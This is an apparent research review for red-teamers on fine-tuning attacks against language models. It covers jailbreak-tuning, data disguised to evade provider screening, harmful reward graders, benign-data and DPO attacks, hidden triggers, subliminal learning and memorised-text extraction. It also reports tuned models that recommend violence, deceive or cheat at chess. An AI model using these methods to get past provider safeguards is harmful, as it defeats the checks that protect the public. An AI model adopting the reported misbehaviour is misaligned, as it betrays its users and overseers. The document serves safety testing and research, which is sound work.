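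The team attacked GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash through Google's Vertex AI, and Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon Bedrock. Because of cost, they ran only some of the tests on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. OpenAI and Amazon screened training data, so the team disguised its files to get past the screening. Vertex AI did not screen training data. The main experiments used 100 harmful examples and three passes through the data.

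To separate the effect of the jailbreak from the effect of the harmful data, the team compared three conditions:

- untuned models, with and without jailbreak prompts
- models tuned on plain harmful data, with and without jailbreak prompts
- models tuned and tested with the same added prompt

Each model received 60 harmful requests, and its answers were given a harmfulness score from 0 to 1 that reflects both whether the model complied and how useful its answers appear.

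The most effective prompts made the model's training to be helpful conflict with its training to refuse. Models tuned on these prompts consistently scored 0.8 or more, close to the maximum. Without harmful tuning, none of the six strong published jailbreaks the team tried reached 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash or 0.5 on the other models. Applying a jailbreak to a model tuned on plain harmful data also achieved only part of the effect, so the jailbreak has to be in the training data as well as in the prompt to work fully.

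Adding a simple instruction about the style of the answer, in both training and testing, could make the attack stronger. GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after tuning on plain harmful data, and 0.7 or more when the testers added the instruction. The instruction did not ask the model to ignore its rules and would not have worked as a jailbreak by itself. Security researchers usually think of such cues as triggers that hide an attack until someone uses them, and Murphy and colleagues say they cannot fully explain why this one also strengthened the attack on GPT-4o.

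The pattern did not always hold on two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, where the team also varied the amount of harmful data, the training settings and the number of passes. With very weak or very strong training, all the attacks did about equally well. In between, the prompts that appealed to helpfulness produced the most harmful models, but a neutral trigger sometimes did better than plain harmful data and sometimes worse. The researchers suspect that the difference is related to the model's capability. Small open models are cheap to attack and good for checking that a pipeline works, but a tester who uses them to pick the strongest attack on GPT-4o may pick the wrong one.

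How well a jailbreak works as a prompt may be a better guide. Jailbreaks that did more damage to untuned models also tended to do more damage after tuning. A tester could therefore use cheap prompting to decide which fine-tuning jobs to run first, although the correlation rests on a small number of jailbreaks, most of which had little effect as prompts.

Since Vertex AI did not screen data, the team could also measure how much disguising the data weakens an attack. An undisguised harmful file made Gemini 1.5 Flash about 50 percentage points more harmful than a disguised one, but for Gemini 2.0 Flash the difference was only about 10 to 20 points. Screening that forces attackers to disguise their data can thus weaken an attack much more on one model than on its successor. Gemini 2.0 Flash was also easier to jailbreak-tune, one of several cases in which the newer model appeared more vulnerable.

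A successful attack is more worrying if the model stays competent. The team tested four OpenAI models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before. GPT-4.1 mini did worse after every kind of fine-tuning. For all four models, the jailbreak-tuned versions matched or beat the versions tuned on plain harmful data.

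The study shows that the tuned models would answer harmful requests and that most kept their general knowledge. Neither MMLU nor the harmfulness score tests whether a model's instructions for a crime would work, and a clear, confident answer can get full marks for harmfulness even if it is wrong. The study relied mainly on a single dataset of harmful questions and answers, so it also provides little evidence about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools.

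The attack cost about $50 per job on closed models. For GPT-4.1, the team reports that it took about 10 minutes of engineering work and less than an hour in total. Fifty dollars is at least 250 times what the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost. Part of the increase presumably comes from the extra data needed to disguise the harmful examples, and part from the price of the newer models. Screening may have made the attack more expensive, but not nearly enough to deter a serious criminal.

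These results are from 2025, and the providers may have changed their checks since then. But the results cover models that are still in use, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

### Rewarding compliance without example answers

Reinforcement fine-tuning lets an attacker train a model to comply with harmful requests without supplying harmful answers. The attacker supplies only the requests and a grader that scores compliance high and refusals low, and the model writes the answers itself.

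A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. If answer i receives the score rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. Suppose a model gives three refusals, which score 0, and one hedged, partly compliant answer, which scores 0.8. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation about 0.35, so the compliant answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each refusal about −0.6. After the update the model complies a little more often. The next group of answers probably contains more compliance for the grader to reward, which would increase compliance further.

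This only works if the answers differ. When all four are refusals, they score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove more generally in *Token Buncher* that the size of the training signal is at most a constant times the square root of the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. A model that refused every harmful request in the same words would therefore be very hard to attack this way, but real models' answers vary enough for the attack to get started.

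The data file for a reinforcement fine-tuning attack can look innocent because it contains dangerous questions but no dangerous answers. A file for refusal training looks the same, and the difference is whether the grader rewards compliance or refusal. Legitimate jobs also use this training method. For example, Thinking Machines describes how the company Mantic used Tinker to train gpt-oss-120b to forecast world events, with a reward for probability estimates that better matched what happened.

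Weitao Feng, a lead author of *Token Buncher*, ran the attack on the same service. *Red Teaming with RL* (Feng, January 1, 2026) describes training Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model with 235 billion weights, on Tinker for less than $40. Feng took the requests from a public dataset that researchers normally use for safety training, and an automatic classifier rewarded harmful answers. The tuned model gave detailed answers to all three dangerous requests printed in the article, which the original model had refused.

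*Red Teaming with RL* demonstrates that one person could retrain a very large model in this way without owning the hardware, but it gives no attack success rate, no comparison with a harmless job and no check that the answers were correct. It mentions no intervention by the service, but it did not test Tinker's defences. Anyone can download Qwen3-235B, but few people have the machines to train it, and the article argues that the cost of hardware used to protect large models from such attacks.

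The measurements come from two peer-reviewed studies. In work presented at a computer security conference in November 2026, Feng and colleagues compared training with harmful rewards to supervised training on harmful data, using three small open-weight models. Both attacks used the same requests and hardware and ran for roughly the same time. To give the supervised attack a fair test, the team ran it at three strengths. The table gives the share of harmful answers on a standard benchmark, followed by accuracy on school-level maths problems.

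| Model | Before the attack | Supervised, weakest setting | Supervised, strongest setting | Harmful rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9% harmful, 81% maths | 33% harmful, 75% maths | 65% harmful, 40% maths | 73% harmful, 79% maths |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% harmful, 89% maths | 30% harmful, 88% maths | 68% harmful, 49% maths | 79% harmful, 89% maths |
| Ministral-8B | 20% harmful, 73% maths | 69% harmful, 74% maths | 71% harmful, 43% maths | 84% harmful, 75% maths |

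On the two Qwen models, supervised attacks left the model either still refusing often or bad at maths. Harmful rewards avoided this trade-off. Feng and colleagues describe the trade-off as general, but it was much milder on Ministral-8B, where even the weakest supervised attack removed most refusals without hurting maths.

The team also asked harmful questions that require expert knowledge of fields such as biology and computer security. Before the attack, Qwen2.5-7B refused most of these questions and answered 15% of them correctly. The best supervised attack raised the share of correct answers to 52%, and training with harmful rewards raised it to 65%. This is the most important difference between the two attacks for estimating real harm.

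In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked five open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families using only 64 harmful requests, without answers. On 820 other requests, the average attack success rate was 9% before training, 85% after supervised training on the same 64 requests with harmful answers, and 96% after training with rewards for harmful answers. Average accuracy on ordinary tasks was 82% before training, 79% after supervised training and 83% after training with rewards.

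The gap between 85% and 96% may be partly due to the set-up, since the reward-based attack made four times as many passes through the data. But Feng and colleagues found a gap in the same direction when they compared the two kinds of attack using roughly equal computing resources. *Bait* (2026), another study of harmful rewards, lists four concurrent papers that also found such rewards more destructive than supervised training on harmful data.

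The two attacks also affect the model's answers differently. Liu and colleagues found that models trained on harmful examples often kept disclaimers or avoided a direct answer, whereas models trained with harmful rewards treated dangerous requests as routine. In models that write out their reasoning first, supervised training on harmful examples left the reasoning empty, while the reward-based attack replaced discussion of ethics with planning how to answer.

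Reward-based training probably preserves abilities better because the model learns from its own answers, whereas a supervised attack trains it to imitate someone else's text. Liu and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far each attack moved the model's output probabilities from the original's. On harmful requests, the figure was 0.18 for the supervised attack and 0.03 for the reward-based one, even though the reward-based attack removed more refusals. A provider that looks for attacks by measuring how much a model has changed could therefore miss the more dangerous one.

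Training only a LoRA add-on, as many services do, did not protect the models either. Training with harmful rewards still had a success rate of 95%, compared with 64% for supervised training, though it required many more passes through the data.

Both studies used open-weight models, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that closed commercial models may respond differently. An attacker on a closed service would also face obstacles that the researchers did not. OpenAI, for example, screens the data for reinforcement fine-tuning jobs and runs the customer's grader on its own platform, where it could inspect what the grader rewards. In the Tinker test, Feng's own code scored the answers, so the service did not need to receive the grader. Testers of a reinforcement fine-tuning service should therefore find out where the scoring happens and submit a harmful grader as well as harmful data, because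 a provider may check only one of them.

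## Attacks that need no openly harmful training data

A provider that screens training files for dangerous requests and answers can still produce an unsafe tuned model. Training on ordinary questions and answers sometimes weakens a model's refusals, and training on flawed code can change how it talks about unrelated subjects. Some published attacks spread or disguise harmful content so that no single example looks suspicious. In other cases, the customer has no bad intent. A tester therefore has to examine how training changed the model as well as what the file contained.

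### Harmless data that weakens refusals

In a 2023 study, Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten harmful examples and also fine-tuned models on public datasets of everyday instructions. Fine-tuning on one of these everyday datasets raised the share of harmful test requests that drew responses with the highest harmfulness rating from under 6% to just over 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to about 16% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. An honest customer could have weakened a model's safeguards this much without noticing.

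Researchers have several explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists some that concern the model, such as refusals that depend on the first few words of an answer or on a small part of the weights. Others concern the data, such as its similarity to the examples used in refusal training. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at how the base model would have responded to the training requests. If the base model tends to refuse a harmless request that the training file answers, fine-tuning trains it away from refusing, and this can carry over to dangerous requests.

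The team fine-tuned three small open-weight models on different kinds of data. An AI judge then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help).

| Training data | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary harmless data | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Harmless requests that the base model tends to refuse | 2.56 | 2.82 | 2.08 |
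| Openly harmful data | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.59 |

With an average of 1.13, at most about 3% of answers can have scored 5. By that measure, ordinary data did far less damage to Llama-3.1-8B than to GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023. But the two studies used different requests, and the models tuned on ordinary data averaged up to 1.69 on another standard benchmark.

A second experiment supports the explanation more directly. The team took 100 harmless tasks, kept the answers fixed and varied only the wording of the requests. The base model refused 6% of the requests in the mildest version and 88% in the strongest. After training, the average harmfulness score was 1.07 for the mildest version and 2.03 for the strongest, and the two intermediate versions fell in order between them. The answers cannot explain the difference because they were identical, but the team ran each version only once.

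An attack can fail even if the base model initially refuses many of the training requests. When the model could recognise these requests by a superficial cue, it apparently learned an exception for that cue and kept refusing dangerous requests. The attack success rate was 5%, compared with 69% for a dataset that had no such cue but that the base model had refused about equally often. Counting refused requests can therefore help flag a risky fine-tuning job, but can't predict how much damage it will do.

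Preference fine-tuning makes the problem worse because a customer may have a good reason to train against refusals. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and a business can try to correct this by marking helpful answers as better than refusals. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues (2026) submitted a handful of these answer-and-refusal pairs, all for harmless requests, to OpenAI's service and then sent the tuned models 300 harmful requests. The "before" figures are calculated from the increases the study reports.

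| Model | Attack success rate before | Attack success rate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 12% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | about 7% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | about 10% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | about 6% | 82% |

No job cost more than $1.70. The size of the effect follows from what DPO optimises. For a prompt x with a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻, training increases the margin

m = log [p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p_base(y⁺ | x)] − log [p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p_base(y⁻ | x)]

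where p_base is the probability under the base model and p_θ the probability under the model in training. The margin grows when the better answer becomes more likely or the worse one less likely. The base model already gave the helpful answers a high probability, so there was little to gain there, and the easiest way to increase the margin was to make refusals less likely. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of dangerous requests that were not in the training data became less likely at the same time. When the team used something other than a refusal as the worse answer, GPT-4o's attack success rate reached only 21%.

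Yoon and colleagues designed this as an attack, but they also tested it as an honest customer might use it, by training Llama-3.1-8B on safe requests that the model had wrongly refused. Needless refusals fell from 8.8% to 0.4%, as the customer would want, but the attack success rate rose from 11% to 87%. Four of five AI auditors never flagged the team's attack data as suspicious, and the fifth flagged it 8% of the time. This is unsurprising, because an honest customer could submit the same file.

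A control job on everyday questions shows what ordinary customers risk, but a job meant to reduce needless refusals needs its own control. The tester should send both tuned models dangerous requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model that answers more of both kinds has lost some of its ability to tell them apart, while one that answers more of only the harmless requests has improved.

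### Training a model to obey

In obedience training, the customer submits harmless requests with harmless answers, but the examples also redefine the assistant as one that carries out every instruction. The new role doesn't include refusing, so the tuned model may stop refusing when it plays it. With ten such examples, Qi, Zeng and colleagues raised the share of responses rated most harmful from near zero to as much as 87% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

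Later results vary widely. In tests by Wang and colleagues, harmfulness scores after the same method averaged between 1.00 and 1.26 on the 520 requests, close to the score for a clear refusal. Yoon and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 24% on Llama-3.1-8B when they trained all the weights and 64% when they trained only a LoRA add-on. Differences in the test prompts may explain part of the disagreement. The harmful requests in the 2023 experiments also invoked the obedient role, and a model may refuse normally when the test prompts leave that role out.

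Obedience training is also easier to notice. Yoon and colleagues found that all five AI auditors flagged the data every time when asked to look for bad intent, although OpenAI's content filter flagged none of it because it contains nothing harmful. The training also damaged the models, so an attacker who wants competent help with a crime would do better with another method. GPT-4o's score on a set of expert-level science questions fell from 33% to 8%.

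A tester should send each harmful request twice, once plainly and once with the role taught in training, and do the same with the base model. If only the tuned model with the role complies, the training has created a weakness that the role triggers. If the base model also complies when given the role, the role is an ordinary jailbreak and the fine-tuning job added little.

### Emergent misalignment

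Flawed training data on one narrow subject can cause bad behaviour on many others. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained undisclosed security holes. Afterwards, the model sometimes recommended violence to people who wanted quick money, or argued that humanity should be eradicated.

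How often the model gave misaligned answers depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites an earlier finding that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6% for 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. The 6% figure is a fairer guide to how often the model gave such answers, since the 20% figure shows what it could do when prompted well.

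Betley and colleagues also trained two control models. One learned from secure code and did not become broadly misaligned. The other learned from the same insecure code, but the users in its training data requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. This largely removed the effect, so the flawed code alone could not explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent matters, because secretly adding a security hole to someone's program implies malice in a way that supplying one to a teacher does not.

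Emergent misalignment differs from a loss of refusals. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found no strong effect on a standard jailbreak benchmark in models that gave harmful answers to innocent questions. A red team that only counts refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

#### Why narrow training spreads

The leading explanation involves personas, the characters that a model learned to imitate from its original training text. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They first showed that training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects made it even more misaligned than training it on insecure code. They then split the model's internal activity into about 2.1 million components and looked for those that had become more active after the training.

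One component, named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the tuned models. This suggests how training on a narrow task could cause broader misalignment. Strengthening the persona helps the model predict bad car advice, but it also makes the persona's other behaviors more likely.

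The reasoning model o3-mini also became more broadly misaligned when the OpenAI team used reinforcement fine-tuning to reward it for wrong answers in a narrow field. A grader's score contains much less information than a written answer, so the training probably strengthened something already in the model. Testers of reinforcement fine-tuning services should therefore try a grader that rewards bad work as well as one that rewards compliance with dangerous requests.

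Studies of open-weight models support the persona explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) amplified single components in four untuned models and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these components and found stories about villains and domination. In Nadaf's experiments, blocking a small set of persona-related directions throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions made no difference. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, which may partly explain why it prevented misalignment.

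This doesn't explain why the model doesn't just learn to give bad advice about cars. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites research suggesting that a broad change of character is easier to learn than a narrow exception. It also mentions a rival explanation, that a model stores many concepts in overlapping form, so strengthening one strengthens its neighbours.

#### How reliable the effect is

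Emergent misalignment varies greatly from model to model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, fine-tuning on insecure code causes it only in versions specialised for programming. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), however, fine-tuning on risky financial advice raised the misaligned share of Llama-3.3-70B's answers from zero to about 41%.

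The broadest comparison so far comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. If a model showed a behaviour at rate r before training and r′ afterwards, its score was

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a rise from 10% to 55% counts as 0.5, or half of the possible deterioration. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's score may reflect lost ability, since it also got worse at ordinary tasks. The two newest models had the lowest scores, but this does not prove that developers have solved the problem. In Qwen3.8-27B, the LoRA add-on could not reach a large part of the model's unusual architecture, so another training method might affect it more.

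The same study shows that a test can easily miss the effect. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions most researchers use. Yet it raised the discrimination score to 0.18. Tuned models with the same result on the eight questions often differed sharply in what they did wrong, especially in how often they deceived. A single rate is therefore a reasonable measure of how large the problem is, but a poor indicator of which kinds of misbehavior a model will show.

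The original control result does not always replicate either. In the 14-billion-weight model that Nadaf studied, training on insecure code produced misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and training on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. This reverses the order Betley and colleagues found in GPT-4o, although rates this low are difficult to compare.

Tests of repairs also need careful controls. The OpenAI team reversed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code, which left 0.1% of answers misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw an equally quick recovery in Qwen2.5-14B, and the recovered model seemed to resist further bad training. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, much of the apparent recovery disappeared and the model was easy to misalign again.

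A tester who suspects emergent misalignment should ask harmless questions far from the subject of the training data and compare the answers with those of the base model. A second model, tuned on the same prompts with sound answers, shows whether the flaws in the original training answers caused the change. The tester should also score coherence and ability separately, because a model that has lost either can give dangerous advice without any change of character. Training should be repeated to measure how much results vary between runs. Domingues and colleagues had the resources for only one run per combination, so their margins of error leave out this variation.

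### Hidden triggers

A hidden trigger is an input feature that switches on behaviour the tuned model otherwise does not show. It may be a word, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes triggers that are long text templates, topics or languages. The training file contains examples of one behaviour with the feature and normal behaviour without it. A model that behaves the same way in both cases gets some examples wrong, so training favours learning the condition.

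A model trained to misbehave only when it sees a trigger can look safe on every standard test because no standard prompt contains the trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one of every 100,000 ordinary prompts, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it. Sampling more answers to the same prompts doesn't help. Jailbreak-tuning creates a related problem, since the tuned model may comply most readily with prompts that contain the jailbreak from its training data.

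Fine-tuning can also create triggers that nobody intended. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the usual eight questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. When the same questions came with instructions that made the prompt resemble a programming task, the rates for one mostly harmless mixture rose to 22% for GPT-4o and 31% for GPT-4.1.

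The same pattern appeared with cooking recipes, some of which contained poison. The poisonous recipes were all for one type of dish. The tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, and its accuracy on a standard test of truthfulness did not fall. When questions concerned the topic of the poisonous recipes, up to 8.7% of its answers to a given question were misaligned. The model had apparently used the difference in topic to learn when to misbehave.

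These results change how Betley and colleagues' educational control should be interpreted. GPT-4.1 trained on that data still passed the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompts resembled the educational requests. A model trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the same prompts, and GPT-4o's rate was only 0.3%. For GPT-4.1, at least, the educational framing had partly hidden the misalignment instead of preventing it.

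Retraining can also hide misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues retrained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, after which the standard questions produced almost no bad answers. Prompts that resembled programming tasks still produced bad answers about 0.4% of the time. The retraining removed most of the original misalignment and the remaining risk is small, but a provider that checked only the standard questions would have concluded that no misalignment was left.

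Li and colleagues tested models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and found that a trigger planted in one language did not work in others, although earlier work had reported near-perfect transfer in larger models. An attack's failure on a small model is therefore weak evidence that a larger one is safe.

A tester who plants a trigger knows what to look for and needs to test the base model and the tuned model, each with and without the trigger. The base model's results show whether the trigger works as a prompt even without fine-tuning. Testing a model that someone else tuned is harder because the tester may not know the trigger. The best available approach is to rewrite the test questions to match the format, topic and style of the customer's training data. The provider has that data, but an outside tester has it only if they submitted it or someone disclosed it.

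### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. For instance, they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers and trained a "student" model on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal more often. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they tuned through OpenAI's service.

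The effect was strongest when teacher and student came from the same base model, and a simplified calculation shows why. Suppose both start from the same weights, and the teacher's trait corresponds to a small change Δ in those weights. The teacher's output on some input then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by about ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive step size. To see whether this moves the student towards the trait, take the product with Δ:

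Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, whatever the input is about, so even imitating the teacher's numbers tends to move the student towards the teacher's weights. If the student started from different weights, it has a different J, and the step isn't guaranteed to help.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that a trait can pass from teacher to student without a shared base model, although sharing one helps a great deal. Many researchers had concluded that a shared base was necessary after Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between unrelated models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students and counted those in which the trait was stronger than in any control student. The last column gives the typical rise, among the students counted, in the probability of naming the teacher's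 animal.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

"Same family" is therefore only a rough guide. Two models with the same name and size can have different starting weights, in which case little transfers from one to the other.

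How the numbers carry the trait is disputed. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the positions that matter most are the few where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, which preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes another explanation, that the student learns a shift in its internal activations similar to the one the teacher's instructions produced.

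The training method also matters, and LoRA, which many hosted services use, makes transfer easier. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on about 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student trained with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights also transferred the preference when students saw far more lists, so LoRA is not the only cause.

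Traits other than a fondness for cats can pass from teacher to student in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. In another experiment, students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untuned model. In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens. A customer who uploads a text file to a hosted service provides only the tokens, so these figures probably overstate the effect there.

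A malicious customer has little use for subliminal learning if a more direct attack is available. The more realistic victim is an honest customer who trains on text from someone else's tuned model. A tester should ask which model wrote the training data and whether it shares a base model with the one being trained. The right control is a student model trained on the same kind of data from an untuned teacher. Feng, Springer and colleagues recommend asking everyday questions as well as direct ones, because many of their student models gave an unrelated answer when asked for a favourite animal but still brought up the teacher's animal in stories.

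### Recovering memorised text

Some attackers want the base model's training data rather than help with a crime. Language models memorise some of their training text, and developers train them not to reproduce private or copyrighted passages. Fine-tuning can undo this safety training, just as it undoes other refusals.

A small change in a model's token probabilities can greatly increase how often it recites a memorised passage. If the model gives each of the next 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, it will recite all 50 exactly about 0.5% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it will do so about 60% of the time. The attacker only has to strengthen the model's tendency to continue a text faithfully, because the passage is already in the weights.

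Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, used fine-tuning as one of two methods to recover training data from commercial models such as ChatGPT. Together, the methods yielded thousands of memorised examples. Pelrine and colleagues carried out a small version of the same attack when they made GPT-4 supply researchers' email addresses.

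Copyrighted books provide a stronger demonstration. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The tuned models reproduced up to 85% to 90% of some books that were not in the tuning data, and the longest unbroken passages exceeded 460 words. Models tuned on a single author's novels also reproduced text by dozens of other authors, so they had not simply learned the books from the customer's file.

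A tester has to separate recall from guessing and copying. The test passages must be absent from the tuning data, and the untuned model must receive the same prompts. Texts published after the base model's training data ends make a good control, because the model cannot have memorised them. For private information, the tester should count only hard-to-guess details about people who have agreed to take part. Long exact matches are the clearest evidence of recall for prose, but one correct phone number may be enough.

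### Leaks through training feedback

Fine-tuning services usually report the training loss to customers, which is low when the model already assigns high probability to the target answers. Customers need this to check whether training is working, but an attacker can use it to learn how the base model responds to a prompt that the attacker is still improving.

In *Fun-tuning*, Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025) used the loss reported by Google's fine-tuning service to develop prompt injections against Gemini models. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI system will later read. They used the loss to compare many candidate texts and kept those that made the desired response more likely. The resulting injections succeeded 65% to 82% of the time, depending on the model, while unoptimised versions succeeded less than half the time. The attacker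 never needs to use the tuned model, because the finished text works against the base model that everyone else uses. Testing the tuned model for safety before release would therefore not stop the attack.

The experiments used Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are now old models, so the success rates may not apply to current ones. The conflict remains, because the feedback that helps an attacker also helps a developer find a badly chosen setting. Loss values may also reveal something about the original training data, since text a model has memorised tends to have an unusually low loss.

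To test for this kind of leak, a red team should record every number the service returns, its precision, and whether it covers a single example or a large batch. The team can then check whether those numbers predict how the base model responds to new prompts. If they do, the team should measure how many of them an attacker could collect before the provider reacts.

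## Measuring whether safeguards survived

The attacks described so far differ in what the customer submits, but a tester can measure their effect on a model's refusals with the same procedure:

1. Test the base model on a set of harmful requests to confirm that it refuses them.
2. Tune a control model on harmless data.
3. Tune the attacked model with the same training method, settings and amount of data.
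4. Put the same requests to all three models, with the same sampling settings and the same number of attempts per request.
5. Grade all the answers in the same way.
6. Check that the attacked model can still do ordinary tasks.
7. Repeat the training with new random seeds. (A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.)

The gap between the base model and the control shows what fine-tuning does by itself, and the gap between the control and the attacked model shows what the attack adds. The control data should resemble the attack data in language and format. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tuned OpenAI models on five harmless datasets. The model tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes answered harmful requests, though not very helpfully or coherently. A tester who compared an attack in a rarely used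 language with an English control could mistake this side effect for part of the attack's effect.

### HEx-PHI and StrongREJECT

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues used HEx-PHI, a test set of 330 harmful requests, with 30 in each of 11 categories. They adapted many of the prompts from earlier red-teaming data and used language models to write others. They left out some uses that OpenAI prohibited, such as tailored legal advice and medical diagnosis, because OpenAI's models mostly complied with those requests before any fine-tuning.

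The categories differ greatly in how dangerous they are, but the attack success rate counts malware and physical harm the same as political campaigning and tailored financial advice. A tuned model that answered every request in the last two categories and refused everything else would score 18%. Testers should therefore report results by category. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* uses only five categories that it calls "genuinely harmful", among them malware, physical harm and hate speech.

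Two studies that both name HEx-PHI may also have used different prompts. According to *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026), the dataset's creators removed the child abuse category from their public copy in August 2024, leaving 300 prompts in 10 categories. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) still describes the set as 330 prompts in 11 categories.

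Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a second set of prompts because they found the existing sets badly made. In AdvBench, a popular set of 520 prompts, 24 ask for bomb-making instructions. Other sets contain questions that nobody could answer or that models answer without a jailbreak. StrongREJECT has 313 prompts in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. The major providers' models refused all of them. A person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour, so the answers are easy to check and fairly safe to handle. For the same reason, a high score shows that a model is willing to help, but is little evidence that it has rare or dangerous knowledge.

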